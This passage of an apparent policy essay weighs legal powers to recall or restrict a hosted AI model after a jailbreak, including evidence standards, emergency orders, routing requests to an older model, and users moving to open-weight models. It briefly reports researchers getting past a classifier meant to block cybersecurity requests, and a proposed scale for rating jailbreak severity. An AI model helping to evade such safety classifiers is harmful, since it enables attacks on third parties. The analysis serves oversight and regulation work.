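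| AI Act, Article 82 | Could support an order to remove the risk, if the service is a high-risk system |
| AI Act, Article 93 | Could support a request to restrict or recall the model, if the Commission finds this necessary and appropriate |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No order until a covered incident has occurred |
| US export controls | None, unless the harms involve foreign access and national security |

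None of these texts has a rule for prediction uncertainty either. An official with a forecast of 20 to 180 harms could not tell from them whether to act on the lower end, the upper end or the average. Phrases such as "sufficient reason" and "serious and substantiated concern" set some standard of evidence, but one official might read them as requiring a 10% chance of serious harm and another a 50% chance. The first official would in effect treat a missed recall as nine times as bad as a false one.

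### Evidence, speed and appeal

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the legal process to be transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". It objected that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. US courts have accepted a similarly strict standard for severe car defects, under which even a negligible number of expected fires is too many. But a carmaker can usually replace the faulty part, whereas Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

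Members of Congress from both parties also criticized the lack of rules. House members called the order "a significant new application of export control authorities" in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security. He expects further rules on releasing advanced models. The current framework, a June executive order, relies on developers volunteering their models for testing up to 30 days before release.

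Kessler's position is partly justified, because nobody can list every dangerous technique in advance, and a precise limit would encourage companies to stay just below it. But the government could set a standard without a numerical limit by committing to state which flaw it has found, what harm it expects and what would end the order. If the details would help attackers, it could give them to the company and a court in confidence.

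Anthropic has proposed criteria that would supply part of such a standard. With partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it is drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak's severity on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. A forecaster would need much of the same information to predict the number of harms. But the score does not rise with the number of users, and the companies drafting the scale would also be subject to it.

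The argument for acting before the evidence is complete is strongest when most of the harm would come early. Suppose someone has just published a jailbreak, and a single large attack is likely within days unless the developer blocks it. Suppose also that an 18-day shutdown would harm users as much as the attack would harm its victims. By the formula for two kinds of mistake, the shutdown is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above 50%. If the developer can build a patch in three days, the shutdown does a sixth as much harm and the required chance falls to about 14%. The required chance does not fall this way when harm accumulates steadily, because a shorter shutdown then prevents proportionally less of it.

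A law could therefore allow a short emergency order on weak evidence and require stronger evidence to extend it. The Kill Switch bill partly does this, since an order takes effect at once and the company gets an answer within about a week. But the bill does not make orders expire, and the first appeal goes to the same official who issued the order. The AI Office's procedure protects companies much better but would be too slow for a jailbreak spreading by the hour.

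Graded measures would make acting on weak evidence less disruptive. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. In June the government could have asked Anthropic to send every request related to cybersecurity to the older model until a fix was ready. Most other users would have noticed no change. But the Amazon researchers had already got past the classifier that recognizes such requests, so officials would have needed to test quickly whether a broader filter would work. An order based on nationality ruled out any such compromise, because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign.

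### Users who move to open-weight models

Shutting down a hosted model may send some of its users to a model with downloadable weights, which nobody can recall. This could realistically happen with the misuse that worried the government in June. One of the eight models that reproduced the exploit was Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its leading models. Moonshot cannot monitor people who run these models privately.

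Harm from users switching to another model could continue after the shutdown ends. If the chat service causes 20 serious harms a month, an 18-day shutdown would prevent at most 12. Suppose 5% of its sessions move permanently to an open-weight model that causes harm three times as often. Those sessions would then cause three harms a month instead of one, and after six months the extra harms would cancel out the shutdown's entire benefit.

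Nobody has published figures on how many people moved to open-weight models in June. The number may have been small, because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' services were still running and easier to use. Determined attackers may prefer open-weight models anyway, in which case a shutdown changes little for them. The objection, taken to its limit, would also rule out action against any hosted model, however dangerous, if a worse one could be downloaded.

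The objection does reveal a gap in the laws. The Kill Switch bill applies only to companies that offer their systems through a hosted service or similar means and earn at least $500 million from the technology, so a developer that only publishes weights could fall outside it. Under the EU's new ban on intimate images, the corrections a provider must make after release depend partly on how it distributed the system, including whether the release was open source. It is realistic to expect less of a developer that has given up control, but this means that releasing the weights can reduce a company's legal duties. The EU limits this advantage by requiring reasonable safeguards before such a system goes on the market, when its developer can still decide not to release it.
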